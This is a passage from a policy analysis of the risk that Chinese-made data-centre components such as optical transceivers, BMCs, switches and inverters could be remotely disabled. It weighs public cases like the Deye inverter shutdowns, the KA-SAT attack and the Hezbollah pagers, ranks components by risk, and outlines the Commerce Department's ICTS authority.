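Swarztrauber and ChinaTalk do differ on how an attacker would gain access to a module. Swarztrauber doesn't say who installs the update, so a reader may well picture a manufacturer in China sending commands straight to a module in Virginia. ChinaTalk repeats a point from *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026), by the market research firm Cignal AI, that a transceiver has no "external management connection". The CMIS documents support ChinaTalk and Cignal AI on this point. Swarztrauber's conclusion is still possible under those documents, but only through an update that the operator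 accepts or a function already in the module at delivery.

Cignal AI goes further than ChinaTalk, and too far, in seeing "no bona fide security risk". Its reasons are that the equipment managing the modules is not Chinese, that hyperscalers often encrypt the links, and that the modules cannot store or analyse data. These are good reasons not to fear spying, but they don't rule out sabotage, because a trustworthy switch will still install a bad update if its operator starts the installation. The claim about storage is also slightly wrong, since every module that follows the standard update method stores at least two copies of its firmware, though it has far too little memory to record traffic at these speeds.

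Supporters of restrictions have made equally sweeping claims. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, said that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*. The report doesn't give a mechanism. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) complains that Washington has offered no evidence for its fears. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry and would presumably say so regardless, but Washington has not made any evidence public.

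The FCC worries that somebody could subtly alter the microcontroller so that it misbehaves after a rare event such as a spike in temperature. Security researchers showed in a 2013 simulation that such an alteration, called a hardware trojan, is feasible in silicon chips generally, and a later group built one into a working chip, according to ChinaTalk. That group wrote that its trojan would "never be encountered by even the most diligent tester". The nearest study in optics, *SerIOS* (2023), considers trojans that a malicious engineer or a compromised chip factory inserts into integrated optical circuits, and relies on periodic checks to catch them. Its example is an optical circuit that multiplies numbers, which is very different from a plug-in module. None of these studies shows a hidden off switch in a transceiver, but they make it hard to argue that inspection would certainly find one.

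OIF is considering an Ethernet-based management connection to replace or supplement the two wires, and wants to tie modules more closely to network management software. The host would probably still stand between the module and the outside world, but Ethernet can carry far more than a 256-byte window, so the connection's limits would be less reassuring.

### What stops, and for how long

A dead transceiver takes down one link, which happens all the time in a data centre, but losing too many links can stop an AI training run. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* explains that companies spread the computing for a leading AI model over thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange huge volumes of data several times a second. Traffic can take another route around a few broken links, with some loss of speed. If too many fail, the GPUs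 spend their time waiting for each other and the run stops.

A hypothetical example, in which every starting figure is an assumption, shows how long recovery could take. Suppose a data centre has 500,000 modules, one maker supplied 40% of them, and all 200,000 of that maker's modules stop on the same day. If staff have enough spares and can swap 2,000 modules a day, replacing all 200,000 takes 200,000 ÷ 2,000 = 100 days.

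That result moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Case | Further assumption | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Staff swap every failed module | Spares for all 200,000 | 100 days |
| A firmware reload revives all of them | One hour each, 10,000 at a time | 20 hours |
| A reload revives 90% | Staff swap the other 20,000 | About 11 days |
| Spares run out | 20,000 spares, then 500 deliveries a day | 370 days |

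In the last case, the spares run out after ten days. The remaining 180,000 modules then arrive at 500 a day, which takes another 360 days, and extra technicians would not help.

A dead fibre link does not block a reload if staff can still reach the switch over a separate management network, because the update comes through the switch. Ratson designed the Linux command in *ethtool* so that a host can update several modules at the same time. Updating 200,000 modules one at a time, at an hour each, would take almost 23 years.

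A reload requires a module that still responds to the host and firmware that staff can trust, but the previous version came from the same maker. Schimmel (2021), in *ethtool*, notes that a module may hold a third copy of its firmware in addition to the two that the host can update. In the discussion of Schimmel's proposal, another developer, Andrew Lunn, suggested that a module could start from a read-only factory copy so that the host could overwrite both of the others. That would rescue a module from a bad update, but it would not help if the factory copy also had the hidden function.

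The 100-day figure also overstates the harm in one way, because a site can resume some services before every module is replaced. If 40% of the nearly 18,500 transceivers in an Nvidia GB200 cluster failed, staff who concentrated on that cluster could replace the 7,400 or so failed units in less than four days. An operator could have its most urgent services running within a week and still be short of capacity for months.

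The example assumes fewer transceivers than a typical AI data centre has, which the Foundation for American Innovation puts in the millions. If a site had two million, the same share needed replacing and the staff still made 2,000 swaps a day, the repair would take 400 days, although a site of that size would presumably employ more people. Even 2,000 swaps a day is ambitious. If a technician needs ten minutes to find the port, change the module, clean the fibre and test the link, they can make 48 swaps in an eight-hour shift, so the site would need about 42 technicians doing nothing else. Other sites with the same modules might need the same technicians and spares that week.

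### Why failure all at once is worse

Operators already plan for broken transceivers by assuming that modules fail independently. If 1% fail in a normal year, our example site loses 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day, and stocks enough spares to replace them. Losing 200,000 at once would equal forty years of ordinary failures.

Backup links also rely on the assumption that failures are independent. Under that assumption, two parallel links that each have a 1% chance of being down are both down only one time in 10,000. But if both contain modules from the same manufacturer, and those modules all stop working at once, the two links fail together.

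Buying from several makers helps less than one might expect, because every fibre link needs a working module at each end. Suppose that 40% of modules fail and that staff installed them without regard to maker. Each end of a link then has a 60% chance of holding a working module, so both ends work in only 36% of links (0.6 × 0.6). The other 64% of links go down, and about 41% of pairs of parallel links (0.64 × 0.64) lose both links.

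The operator can avoid much of this by planning ahead. If both ends of each link use modules from the same maker, disabling 40% of the modules takes down 40% of the links. If the parallel link also uses a different maker, every pair keeps at least one working link. This reduces purchasing flexibility somewhat and requires the operator to know who made each module, which can be difficult when it carries another company's label.

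### Switches and baseboard management controllers

A network switch is a full computer with its own operating system, and operators manage it over a network. If it fails, everything that connects only through it is cut off. Some data centres use software-defined networking, in which a central program, the controller, decides how traffic flows through all the switches. *Software-Defined Network (SDN) Data Plane Security* (2018), a survey of research on attacks and defences, reports that a compromised switch can send the controller false information about the network, even if the two authenticate each other. The switch can also flood the controller with requests. One compromised switch could therefore do harm well beyond the devices directly connected to it.

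Judged only by function, a switch is much more dangerous than a transceiver. Switches matter less in the argument over Chinese hardware because, as Cignal AI points out, the equipment that manages the Chinese modules in American data centres is not Chinese. Staff with clean copies of a switch's software and settings can reload them in hours, but new switches could take weeks to arrive.

A BMC has at least as much authority over its server. A diagram by SNIA, a data-storage industry association, shows it connected to the network controller, the chassis and the power supply. In discussing a disputed claim about implants in server boards, CSIS's *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* describes control of a BMC as persistent, privileged access that evades standard defences. Even if that claim is false, someone with working access to a site's BMCs could turn off thousands of servers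 at once.

An outside signal can reach a baseboard management controller (BMC) through the management network if that network is connected to the internet. A careful operator keeps it off the internet, and the BMC's maker then has no more of a live connection than a transceiver's maker does. But a BMC accepts commands over the network, so an intruder who gets into the management network can reach every BMC on it.

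Defences are better developed here than for transceivers. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, has written guidance on authenticating all changeable firmware in a server, including the BMC's, and recovering a device when the check fails. In a related design of the project's, the server or an outside service lists the devices present, collects a measurement of each one's firmware, verifies the device's certificate and signature, then accepts the device or takes remedial action.

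Such a system would catch firmware altered after the maker released it, but not a bad version that the maker itself released, unless somebody had reviewed the code first. The BMC therefore poses the same problem as the transceiver, but it has far more power over the machine. Recovery takes hours if the BMC can reload clean firmware from a protected copy. If it can't, staff may have to replace the main board, which is slower and more expensive than changing a transceiver.

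### Power and cooling

Makers of power equipment such as inverters and battery systems often sell remote monitoring, so they may well have a live connection to a customer's equipment. The Deye case shows that a maker can use such a connection to turn equipment off. A data centre can refuse the service or isolate the equipment, but no public survey shows how many have done so.

The damage from disabling an uninterruptible power supply, which keeps the servers running during an interruption until the generators start, depends on its design. In a common design, the servers' electricity always passes through an inverter. If the inverter fails, the unit normally switches to a bypass that feeds grid power straight to the servers. The site stays up but is unprotected, so the failure is serious mainly if the grid fails too. In other designs, the inverter does nothing until an outage, and a disabled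 one could go unnoticed until then. Large units are heavy and need electricians to install them, so replacing all of a site's units could take months.

Battery packs have their own management system, which disconnects them if they overheat or charge incorrectly. A false disconnection would remove the battery backup. In Feith's more alarming scenario, an attacker raises and lowers the power draw of many sites at once. This requires control over how the equipment behaves, which is considerably harder than turning it off.

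Power meters run firmware, and many report over a network, but they only measure. On a large site the main current does not pass through the meter, so if a meter fails, the operator loses data but not power. However, if software cuts load automatically in response to the readings, a false reading could turn off equipment that was working properly. Operators can guard against this by comparing several meters before cutting load.

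Cooling controllers deserve more attention than they get. A rack that turns a megawatt of electricity into heat cannot run for long without coolant. The chips would slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage, so the likely result is an outage with most of the hardware intact. Contractors often maintain building equipment remotely, which gives outside signals a possible route to the controllers, and Volt Typhoon's intrusions gave it access that could have affected server-room cooling. But a site has far fewer cooling controllers than transceivers, and staff can often run pumps and valves by hand while they replace a controller. It is uncertain how well this would work with the newest racks, which produce so much heat that staff would have little time to react.

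A fan is mostly a motor, and in a server the baseboard management controller (BMC) usually sets its speed, so the danger lies in the BMC's firmware and who supplies it. Some fans contain a small controller, but they rarely connect to anything outside the machine, and a technician can replace a fan in minutes.

### Cellular modules and parts with no logic

A cellular module connects a device to the mobile phone network. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, explains that some routers use one as a backup when the main connection fails, and that such products are increasingly common in industrial systems. FDD is mainly worried about surveillance, but the modules also matter for remote disablement because a signal can come in over the air without passing through the data centre's firewall.

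Losing the cellular module itself would do little harm, because it is only a backup. It matters because it can expose the equipment behind it. The maker of a cooling controller can't reach it on an isolated network, but may be able to once somebody installs a maintenance router with a cellular link. An attacker would still need the module to pass commands on and the controller to accept them, so the module's presence alone proves little. But an operator who doesn't know about the module may wrongly believe that outside signals can't reach the equipment. WireScreen's *The Connected-Device Race* says that a router with an American brand, assembled in Vietnam, can contain a module from the Chinese maker Quectel that no parts list discloses. WireScreen sells supplier checks, so it profits from this kind of worry. Operators can look for unexpected cellular links themselves by opening a sample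 of devices.

Optical fibre, pipes, racks and basic transformers have no code and nothing that could receive a command. Passive copper cables are almost as simple. OIF's management standard covers them because the host can read a cable's identity and capabilities, but they have no laser or signal processor to turn off. A maker could deliver any of these parts with a defect but could not choose the day it appears. A networked sensor or electronic control added to a transformer needs to be assessed separately against the four questions, and the answers matter more because transformers take a long time to replace.

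### The ranking

The ranking below assumes that a company under a rival government's direction makes the part and writes its code. It is a judgement based on what each component does, and a particular site's wiring could change it. Inverters and battery systems come first because their makers are the most likely to have a live connection to them, and because they are slow to replace. BMCs and switches come next because they accept commands over a network and control other equipment. Transceivers are harder to reach remotely than any of these, but there are so many of them that recovery would be slow. Cooling controllers rank just below transceivers because staff can sometimes run the cooling by hand.

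Accounting for current supply would change the order for American sites. Transceivers would move to or near the top because Chinese firms supply so many of them, and switches would fall well down the list.

| Rank | Part | Changeable code? | Can an outside signal reach it? | What stops if it fails? | How fast can staff replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inverters and battery systems | Yes | Often, if the maker monitors them remotely | Backup power, and sometimes the main supply | Weeks to months |
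| 2 | Baseboard management controllers | Yes | Through the management network or an update | The server, and possibly thousands at once | Hours by reload, much longer for new boards |
| 3 | Network switches | Yes | Through the management network or an update | Every machine that depends on the switch | Hours by reload, possibly weeks for new units |
| 4 | Optical transceivers | Yes | Only through the host, usually as an update | One link each, a whole cluster if many fail | Minutes each, months for a mass failure |
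| 5 | Cooling controllers | Yes | Sometimes, through remote maintenance | Racks, within a short time | Hours to days, with manual control meanwhile |
| 6 | Cellular modules | Yes | Yes, over the phone network | A backup connection | Hours to days, once staff find them |
| 7 | Power meters | Yes | Often | Measurements, unless software acts on them | Hours to days |
| 8 | Fans | Little or none | Rarely, except through the BMC | Cooling for one machine | Minutes |
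| 9 | Fibre, pipes, racks, basic transformers | No | No | Anything from one link to the whole site | Minutes for a cable, possibly years for a transformer |

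## What known cases of remote shutdown and hidden access show

Inverters are first in that ranking partly because their makers often keep a live connection to them. One of the best-known cases of a supplier's equipment shutting down while customers were using it also involves inverters, though these were in private homes.

### Products that stopped working after the sale

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message. On 19 November, EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, complained about the "unauthorized disabling" of homeowners' inverters and said the on-screen messages mentioned exclusivity agreements.

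The dispute was over who could sell Deye's inverters in the United States. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the American company Sol-Ark sells inverters that contain Deye's hardware and software. Sol-Ark said the deactivated units were Deye-branded inverters that other sellers had brought into the United States and Puerto Rico without authorisation, and that it had no control over what Deye did. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that Sol-Ark offered affected households equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year.

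Feith told Congress that Deye had disabled the equipment remotely. Deye denies this. It told heise online that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a message, and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. Deye said its contracts forbid distributors to sell products in the United States that lack UL certification, a safety mark. It said the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display a warning if the check fails.

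This denial is narrow. Deye explained the message but not why the inverters stopped, and an automatic check built in by the maker can disable a machine just as well as an engineer at a keyboard. BornCity reports that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If that is right, the check probably depends on a response from outside the house, and whoever controls that response can change it.

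The Deye case is good evidence that a supplier can keep access to equipment after selling it, though not evidence of sabotage. The motive appears to have been commercial, and nobody has shown that the Chinese government was involved. The case also gives little indication of how many machines Deye could have stopped. BornCity also mentions shutdowns in Britain and Pakistan, but Deye's statement contradicts this.

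Owners' precautions do not always work, either. heise online's *Balcony power plants* describes a separate episode in which Deye sent an automatic firmware update to its small balcony inverters, and some of them stopped producing electricity. The update reached even owners who had blocked a particular internet address in their firewalls. The problem seemed to affect mainly people who had not connected an external relay, a safety part that Deye had supplied later to meet a German standard. The shutdown looks like a compliance measure or a mistake. A hyperscaler would presumably block all of a device's outside traffic, a much better defence than blocking one address.

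People other than the maker can also misuse such a connection. In April 2026 the security firm Jakkaru disclosed a flaw in a microinverter from another Chinese company, AP Systems. An attacker could have taken over the devices through the internet and shut down tens of thousands of them at once, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026). AP Systems fixed the flaw after Jakkaru reported it. Other companies sell the same model under their own names, so some owners may not have known that the warning applied to them. Axios reported that the administration cited vulnerabilities to cyberattack and supply-chain manipulation when the FCC moved against foreign inverters in July 2026.

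During the war in Ukraine, someone on the supplier's side used a remote shutdown against thieves. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol, taking 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million. The troops moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but could not start the harvesters because they had been locked remotely.

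The account of the lock comes from one local contact, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The contact did not say who had sent the command. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, attributes the lock to the dealership, Agrotek, but it relies on CNN's report. If the account is accurate, a seller can still control a machine after it has changed hands, crossed a front line and travelled a long way, and a local dealer, not only the manufacturer, may have that control.

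The contact said, however, that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to get around the lock, and that they could still sell the harvesters for parts. A lock of this kind only delays people who want to use the equipment. The length of the delay depends on their technical skill, and a large cloud company has far more of that than a farm near Grozny.

Deye's check was also meant to enforce a sales contract, and the harvesters' lock was also meant to deter theft. Because remote locks have ordinary uses like these, finding one in a device is not in itself a sign of planned sabotage.

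### Access that buyers did not expect

Some inverters allegedly contain radios that buyers were not told about. On 14 May 2025 Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that American energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese equipment after unexplained communication parts were discovered. Utilities usually put inverters behind a firewall to stop them communicating directly with China, but a cellular radio inside the case would bypass the firewall.

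Two unnamed people told Reuters that American experts who take grid equipment apart to check its security had found parts that the product documents did not list, according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Experts found rogue devices, including hidden cellular radios, in Chinese-made power inverters*. One of them said experts had also found similar devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over nine months. Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined.

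The article gives no model number or photograph, and doesn't state whether the parts were switched on or had ever sent anything. pv magazine (2025), which covers the solar industry, said that it could not verify the claims. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), Bruce Schneier, a well-known security specialist with no evident reason to protect Chinese inverter makers, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

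The story also grew as others repeated it. The passage Schneier quotes places the cellular radios in batteries. Security Affairs, citing The Times, places them in inverters and links them to a fear that China may have planted covert malware across the American and European grids. TechCentral's *Rogue communication devices allegedly found in Chinese inverters* (2025) did keep the word "allegedly".

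An undocumented radio could be a back door, or it could be a part that the maker fits to every unit because using one circuit board for all models is cheaper, and then leaves out of the manual for models that don't use it. Outsiders can't tell which without examining the hardware. If officials have it, they could settle much of the argument by publishing one teardown. Without that, the report gives some reason to inspect equipment for radios, as FDD's warnings about cellular modules do, but it gives very little reason to believe that Beijing has planted them. DW, the German broadcaster, says there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid, although one expert it interviewed insisted that "the threat is real".

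A test of buses in Norway produced much better evidence, because the buyer ran it and published its findings. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) gives the results.

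Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, while the Dutch bus could not receive software over the air. Yutong could reach the system that manages the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter's published findings do not describe anyone doing so. The cameras had no internet connection, which ruled out the kind of spying that Ruter had partly set out to test for. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software-update platform that lists Yutong as a customer, and the platform's provider has fixed them.

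Electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports Yutong's denial that anyone could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software. Ruter had not claimed otherwise, and had already said that nobody could drive the buses remotely. Yutong's more relevant reply, in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, is that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power system, though Yutong may have been describing only how it uses its access, not everything that access would allow.

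Movia, a Danish transport company, was less alarmed by the same research. It told the Associated Press that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of a bus, and that the Norwegian advisers considered the problem common to any vehicle with such electronics, whoever makes it. Danish authorities had reported no cases of buses being shut off, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025).

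ScandAsia describes Yutong's access to the bus as legitimate and intended for maintenance, and electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) notes that Yutong had not hidden it as well as one would expect of a back door built for sabotage. Ruter found only one route from the outside to the bus's critical functions, so outside access is easy to cut off. The operator is building firewalls and delaying incoming signals so that its staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus.

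The Norwegian test showed that the supplier had kept a path into the equipment, as the sabotage argument assumes. But the operator found that path in a single round of testing and could block it without scrapping its 100-plus buses from the supplier, which weakens another of the argument's premises. If a regional bus operator can do this, Amazon and Microsoft can too, at least for access that a supplier has not tried to hide.

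Suppliers sometimes leave even cruder openings. In 2025, according to Axios, two researchers reported that the Chinese company Unitree had shipped its Go1 robot dogs with an apparent back door that let anyone spy on their owners. This looks more like carelessness than the work of an intelligence service, which would be unlikely to choose an opening that anyone could use.

### Sabotage by states

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite internet modems stopped working across Europe. They belonged to customers of KA-SAT, a network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains how it happened:

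1. An intruder got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that gives staff remote access.
2. From there the intruder moved through the trusted management network to the part that operators use to run the modems.
3. The intruder then sent ordinary management commands to a large number of home modems at the same time. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' memory, so they could no longer join the network.

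The 2022 Viasat hack took down most of the modems active in Ukraine. Large numbers elsewhere in Europe went offline within about 45 minutes. The attack also disrupted remote control of 5,800 wind turbines, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The European Union blamed Russia in May 2022.

The KA-SAT attack matters to the sabotage argument because of its timing. A state chose the first day of a war to disable thousands of communications devices at once. Volt Typhoon's intrusions suggest only that China has prepared for something similar.

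But the attackers had no help from a supplier. Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with its software, firmware or supply chain, or misused the normal update process. The modems' country of origin was irrelevant, so a rule against Russian hardware would not have stopped the attack, though better security on the management network might have. KA-SAT is therefore weak support for a ban on Chinese components, but it is a good reason to worry about BMCs, which also accept commands from a management network.

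A factory reset could fully restore the modems that the attack had disabled. Even so, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors within five weeks, because for many customers a new modem was the quickest fix. The network's core was stable again within days, but dealing with thousands of modems in people's homes took longer. A data centre has its own technicians on site, which should help it recover.

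Israel attacked Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, through the supply chain. On 17 September 2024 Hezbollah members' pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, wore disguises while explaining the operation in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*.

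Mossad began with the walkie-talkies, more than a decade before it used them. It built explosives into their batteries in Israel and sold Hezbollah over 16,000 of the radios through shell companies, at prices high enough to avoid suspicion. In 2022 it turned to pagers. Hezbollah was already buying from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, so Mossad set up firms, including one in Hungary, that obtained a licence to use its brand. Mossad then made the pagers itself and hired the saleswoman Hezbollah knew, who didn't know whom she was working for. By September 2024 Hezbollah had about 5,000 of these pagers.

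CBS News reports that the pager attack killed about 30 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000. AFP's *Israel PM Netanyahu says he okayed pager attacks that killed 40* (2024) gives a death toll of 40 in its title. Israel's responsibility is not seriously disputed. Prime Minister Netanyahu told his cabinet in November 2024 that he had approved the attack. DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024) calls this the first explicit Israeli claim of responsibility.

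This case supports more of the argument than any other. A state planted a hidden function in equipment, left it dormant for as long as ten years, and used it in a war. The buyers had good reason to be suspicious but did not find it in time. One of the agents also confirmed that such a weapon works only once, saying that Mossad could not use the pagers again "because we already did that".

Mossad's director gave the order when he did partly because of hints that Hezbollah was growing suspicious. Similarly, a government with a hidden switch in American equipment might use it early if it expected an inspection to find the switch. Washington would have to consider this risk before announcing a search of every installed transceiver.

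The pager case differs from the Chinese case in two large ways, however. First, Mossad set up its own supplier rather than compelling an existing company to betray its customers. It hid behind a Taiwanese brand and a Hungarian firm, so a buyer who had screened suppliers by nationality would have had to look through several layers of ownership to find Israel. Rules about who owns a supplier protect poorly against a state that is willing to create one. Second, the pagers were bombs, which need no update channel, network access or knowledge of the buyer's firmware. The case shows how far a state will go, but it is not evidence about whether Innolight could switch off a transceiver.

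### Server boards and AI chips

The most famous allegation about data-centre hardware is also the least substantiated. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server boards from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer, and gained access to about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The story drew on 17 anonymous sources, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*.

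Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. That December, Supermicro said an outside audit had found no malicious parts on its boards (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). Supermicro had an obvious interest in that result. So did Amazon and Apple, but companies rarely make such specific denials to Congress when they think a document contradicting them might surface later.

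Bloomberg did not back down. In February 2021 Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, made three claims:

- In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines.
- In 2014 Intel discovered that a Chinese hacking group had got into its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
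- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip on one manufacturer's boards.

Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It said that neither the government nor any customer had ever contacted it about such investigations, and that the National Security Agency could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg described had happened. The claim about Intel, the least unusual of the three, was the only one that Supermicro did not flatly reject. The company said that an Intel employee had raised a question it could not verify, but that it had taken steps anyway and had also replaced the old update site with a more secure one.

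Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, thought some kind of espionage might have occurred but noted that Bloomberg's new article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and that nobody had produced a chip. Bloomberg had not retracted either story at that time. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, had already argued that if someone had put such chips on boards in bulk, a photograph would have appeared.

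The attack is technically possible. According to CyberScoop, computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver explained in Lawfare that a rogue chip would need only two connections to feed false code to a board's BMC. Schneier agreed that the attack was plausible but said there are easier and less visible ways to open a back door. This is probably the best argument against the story, since an agency that can alter firmware has little reason to plant a chip that someone could find.

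Bloomberg's 2018 story described spying. Even if it were entirely true, it would support the premises about access and detection but would not show an intention to disable anything. No chip has turned up in the seven years since, so it is hard to give the story much weight.

A real BMC attack came to light in 2025, and it exploited a flaw in American firmware. In March, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in American Megatrends' BMC software that let an outsider take full control without a password. On 25 June, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, and federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

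An attacker with this access could alter the firmware, put servers into an endless restart loop that staff could stop only by going to the machines, or send voltage commands that permanently destroy hardware. Eclypsium says that this could spread from one BMC to thousands of servers. The company sells protection against such attacks and calls the prospect "nightmare fuel", so it may be overstating the danger a little. The underlying concern is still sound, because Eclypsium showed in 2019 that an attacker could leave altered BMC firmware on a rented cloud server, where it would remain when the next customer rented the machine.

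CISA's notice listed the 2025 flaw as exploited but gave no details of the attackers, their targets or their aims, according to an Ars Technica article quoted on a New Zealand mailing list. The attackers may have been spies, criminals or someone else, and there is no public sign that they destroyed a server. The case supports the premise that the damage could be large, but not the premise that the danger comes from the supplier's government, because the supplier is American and the fault appears to be accidental.

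China has the same worry about American hardware. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. The Associated Press reported that Washington had cleared the chip for sale again about two weeks earlier. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

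Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also says that its chips should not have any, in answer to American policymakers who wanted to require them.

The regulator offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained a switch, but its suspicion had some basis. Members of Congress had proposed controls of this kind, and a Chinese buyer might reasonably wonder whether Nvidia could refuse an American order and keep quiet about it. US officials ask much the same question about Innolight. Nvidia's denial deserves about as much weight as TP-Link's, because each company knows its own products best and has the strongest commercial reason to deny the claim. If the Chinese accusation is too thin to act on, the same standard should apply to the unnamed sources in the inverter story.

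### Capability, use and intent

None of these incidents involved a supplier or government sabotaging a data centre through its hardware. The exploitation of the BMC flaw comes closest, but its purpose is unknown. No government in these cases ordered a genuine supplier to disable its customers' equipment. Deye's machines stopped over a sales dispute, the KA-SAT attackers broke into someone else's network, and Israel posed as a supplier. The belief that Beijing could compel a Chinese company to disable equipment it has sold therefore depends on China's laws and politics, because none of these incidents provides a precedent.

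In the table, "capability" means that someone has shown a way to disable the equipment or gain hidden access to it. "Use" means that someone did so outside a test. "Intent" means there is evidence that whoever did it wanted to cause harm through the equipment.

| Case | Demonstrated capability | Demonstrated use | Demonstrated intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery from Melitopol, 2022 | Probably, on one unnamed contact's word | Probably, on the same contact's word | No, the aim was to defeat thieves |
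| Viasat's KA-SAT modems, 2022 | Yes, through the management network | Yes | Yes, to cut communications in a war |
| Hezbollah's pagers and radios, 2024 | Yes, through explosives | Yes | Yes, Israel acknowledged it |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | Yes, though Deye denies remote control | Yes, units stopped working | No, the motive appears commercial |
| Undocumented devices in inverters and batteries, 2025 | Unproven | None reported | None shown |
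| Yutong buses, 2025 | Access yes, shutdown only in theory | None reported | None shown |
| AP Systems microinverters, 2026 | Yes, by security researchers | None reported | None shown |
| Supermicro boards, 2018 and 2021 claims | Plausible, but no chip in public | Alleged spying, denied | Alleged spying, not sabotage |
| BMC flaw CVE-2024-54085, 2025 | Yes | Yes, but the effects are unknown | Unknown |
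| Nvidia's H20 chip, 2025 | Alleged and denied | None alleged | None shown |

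## How the Commerce Department's ICTS power works

The Commerce Department can use its power over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) to restrict a supplier's equipment once the commerce secretary finds that it poses a risk. The secretary can make that finding before anything has gone wrong, even if no government has ordered sabotage. Until the secretary makes such a finding about a supplier or a kind of equipment, no ICTS restriction applies, so companies can currently buy Chinese transceivers without breaking any ICTS rule.

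### The chain of authority

Commerce's power comes down from Congress in four steps:

1. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the terms on which a president can declare a national emergency. An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it.
2. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 adds economic powers. Once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, he can investigate, regulate or forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.
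3. Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed on 15 May 2019, declares an emergency of this kind over ICTS and delegates the president's powers to the commerce secretary.
4. Commerce's own rules, in part 791 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, set out how the secretary uses those powers.

Commerce's rules cannot go beyond what IEEPA allows, and if a president let the emergency lapse, the department would lose its basis for new restrictions. Presidents have renewed it so far. The editors' notes to the order in Federal Register (2019) list a notice from 11 May 2026, the usual time of year for a renewal.

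In the order, Trump found that the "unrestricted acquisition or use" of adversaries' technology makes it easier for those adversaries to create and exploit weaknesses, with potentially catastrophic effects. He also found that the threat exists in individual purchases and in whole classes of purchases, which is why Commerce can regulate a category of equipment as well as investigate a company.

The order gave Commerce 150 days, until October 2019, to publish rules. Commerce published a proposal that November and an interim version on 19 January 2021, the day before Trump's first term ended. The Biden administration kept the interim rules and published the final version, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, in the Federal Register in December 2024. It took effect on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office. The power has remained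 in place through two changes of party in the White House.

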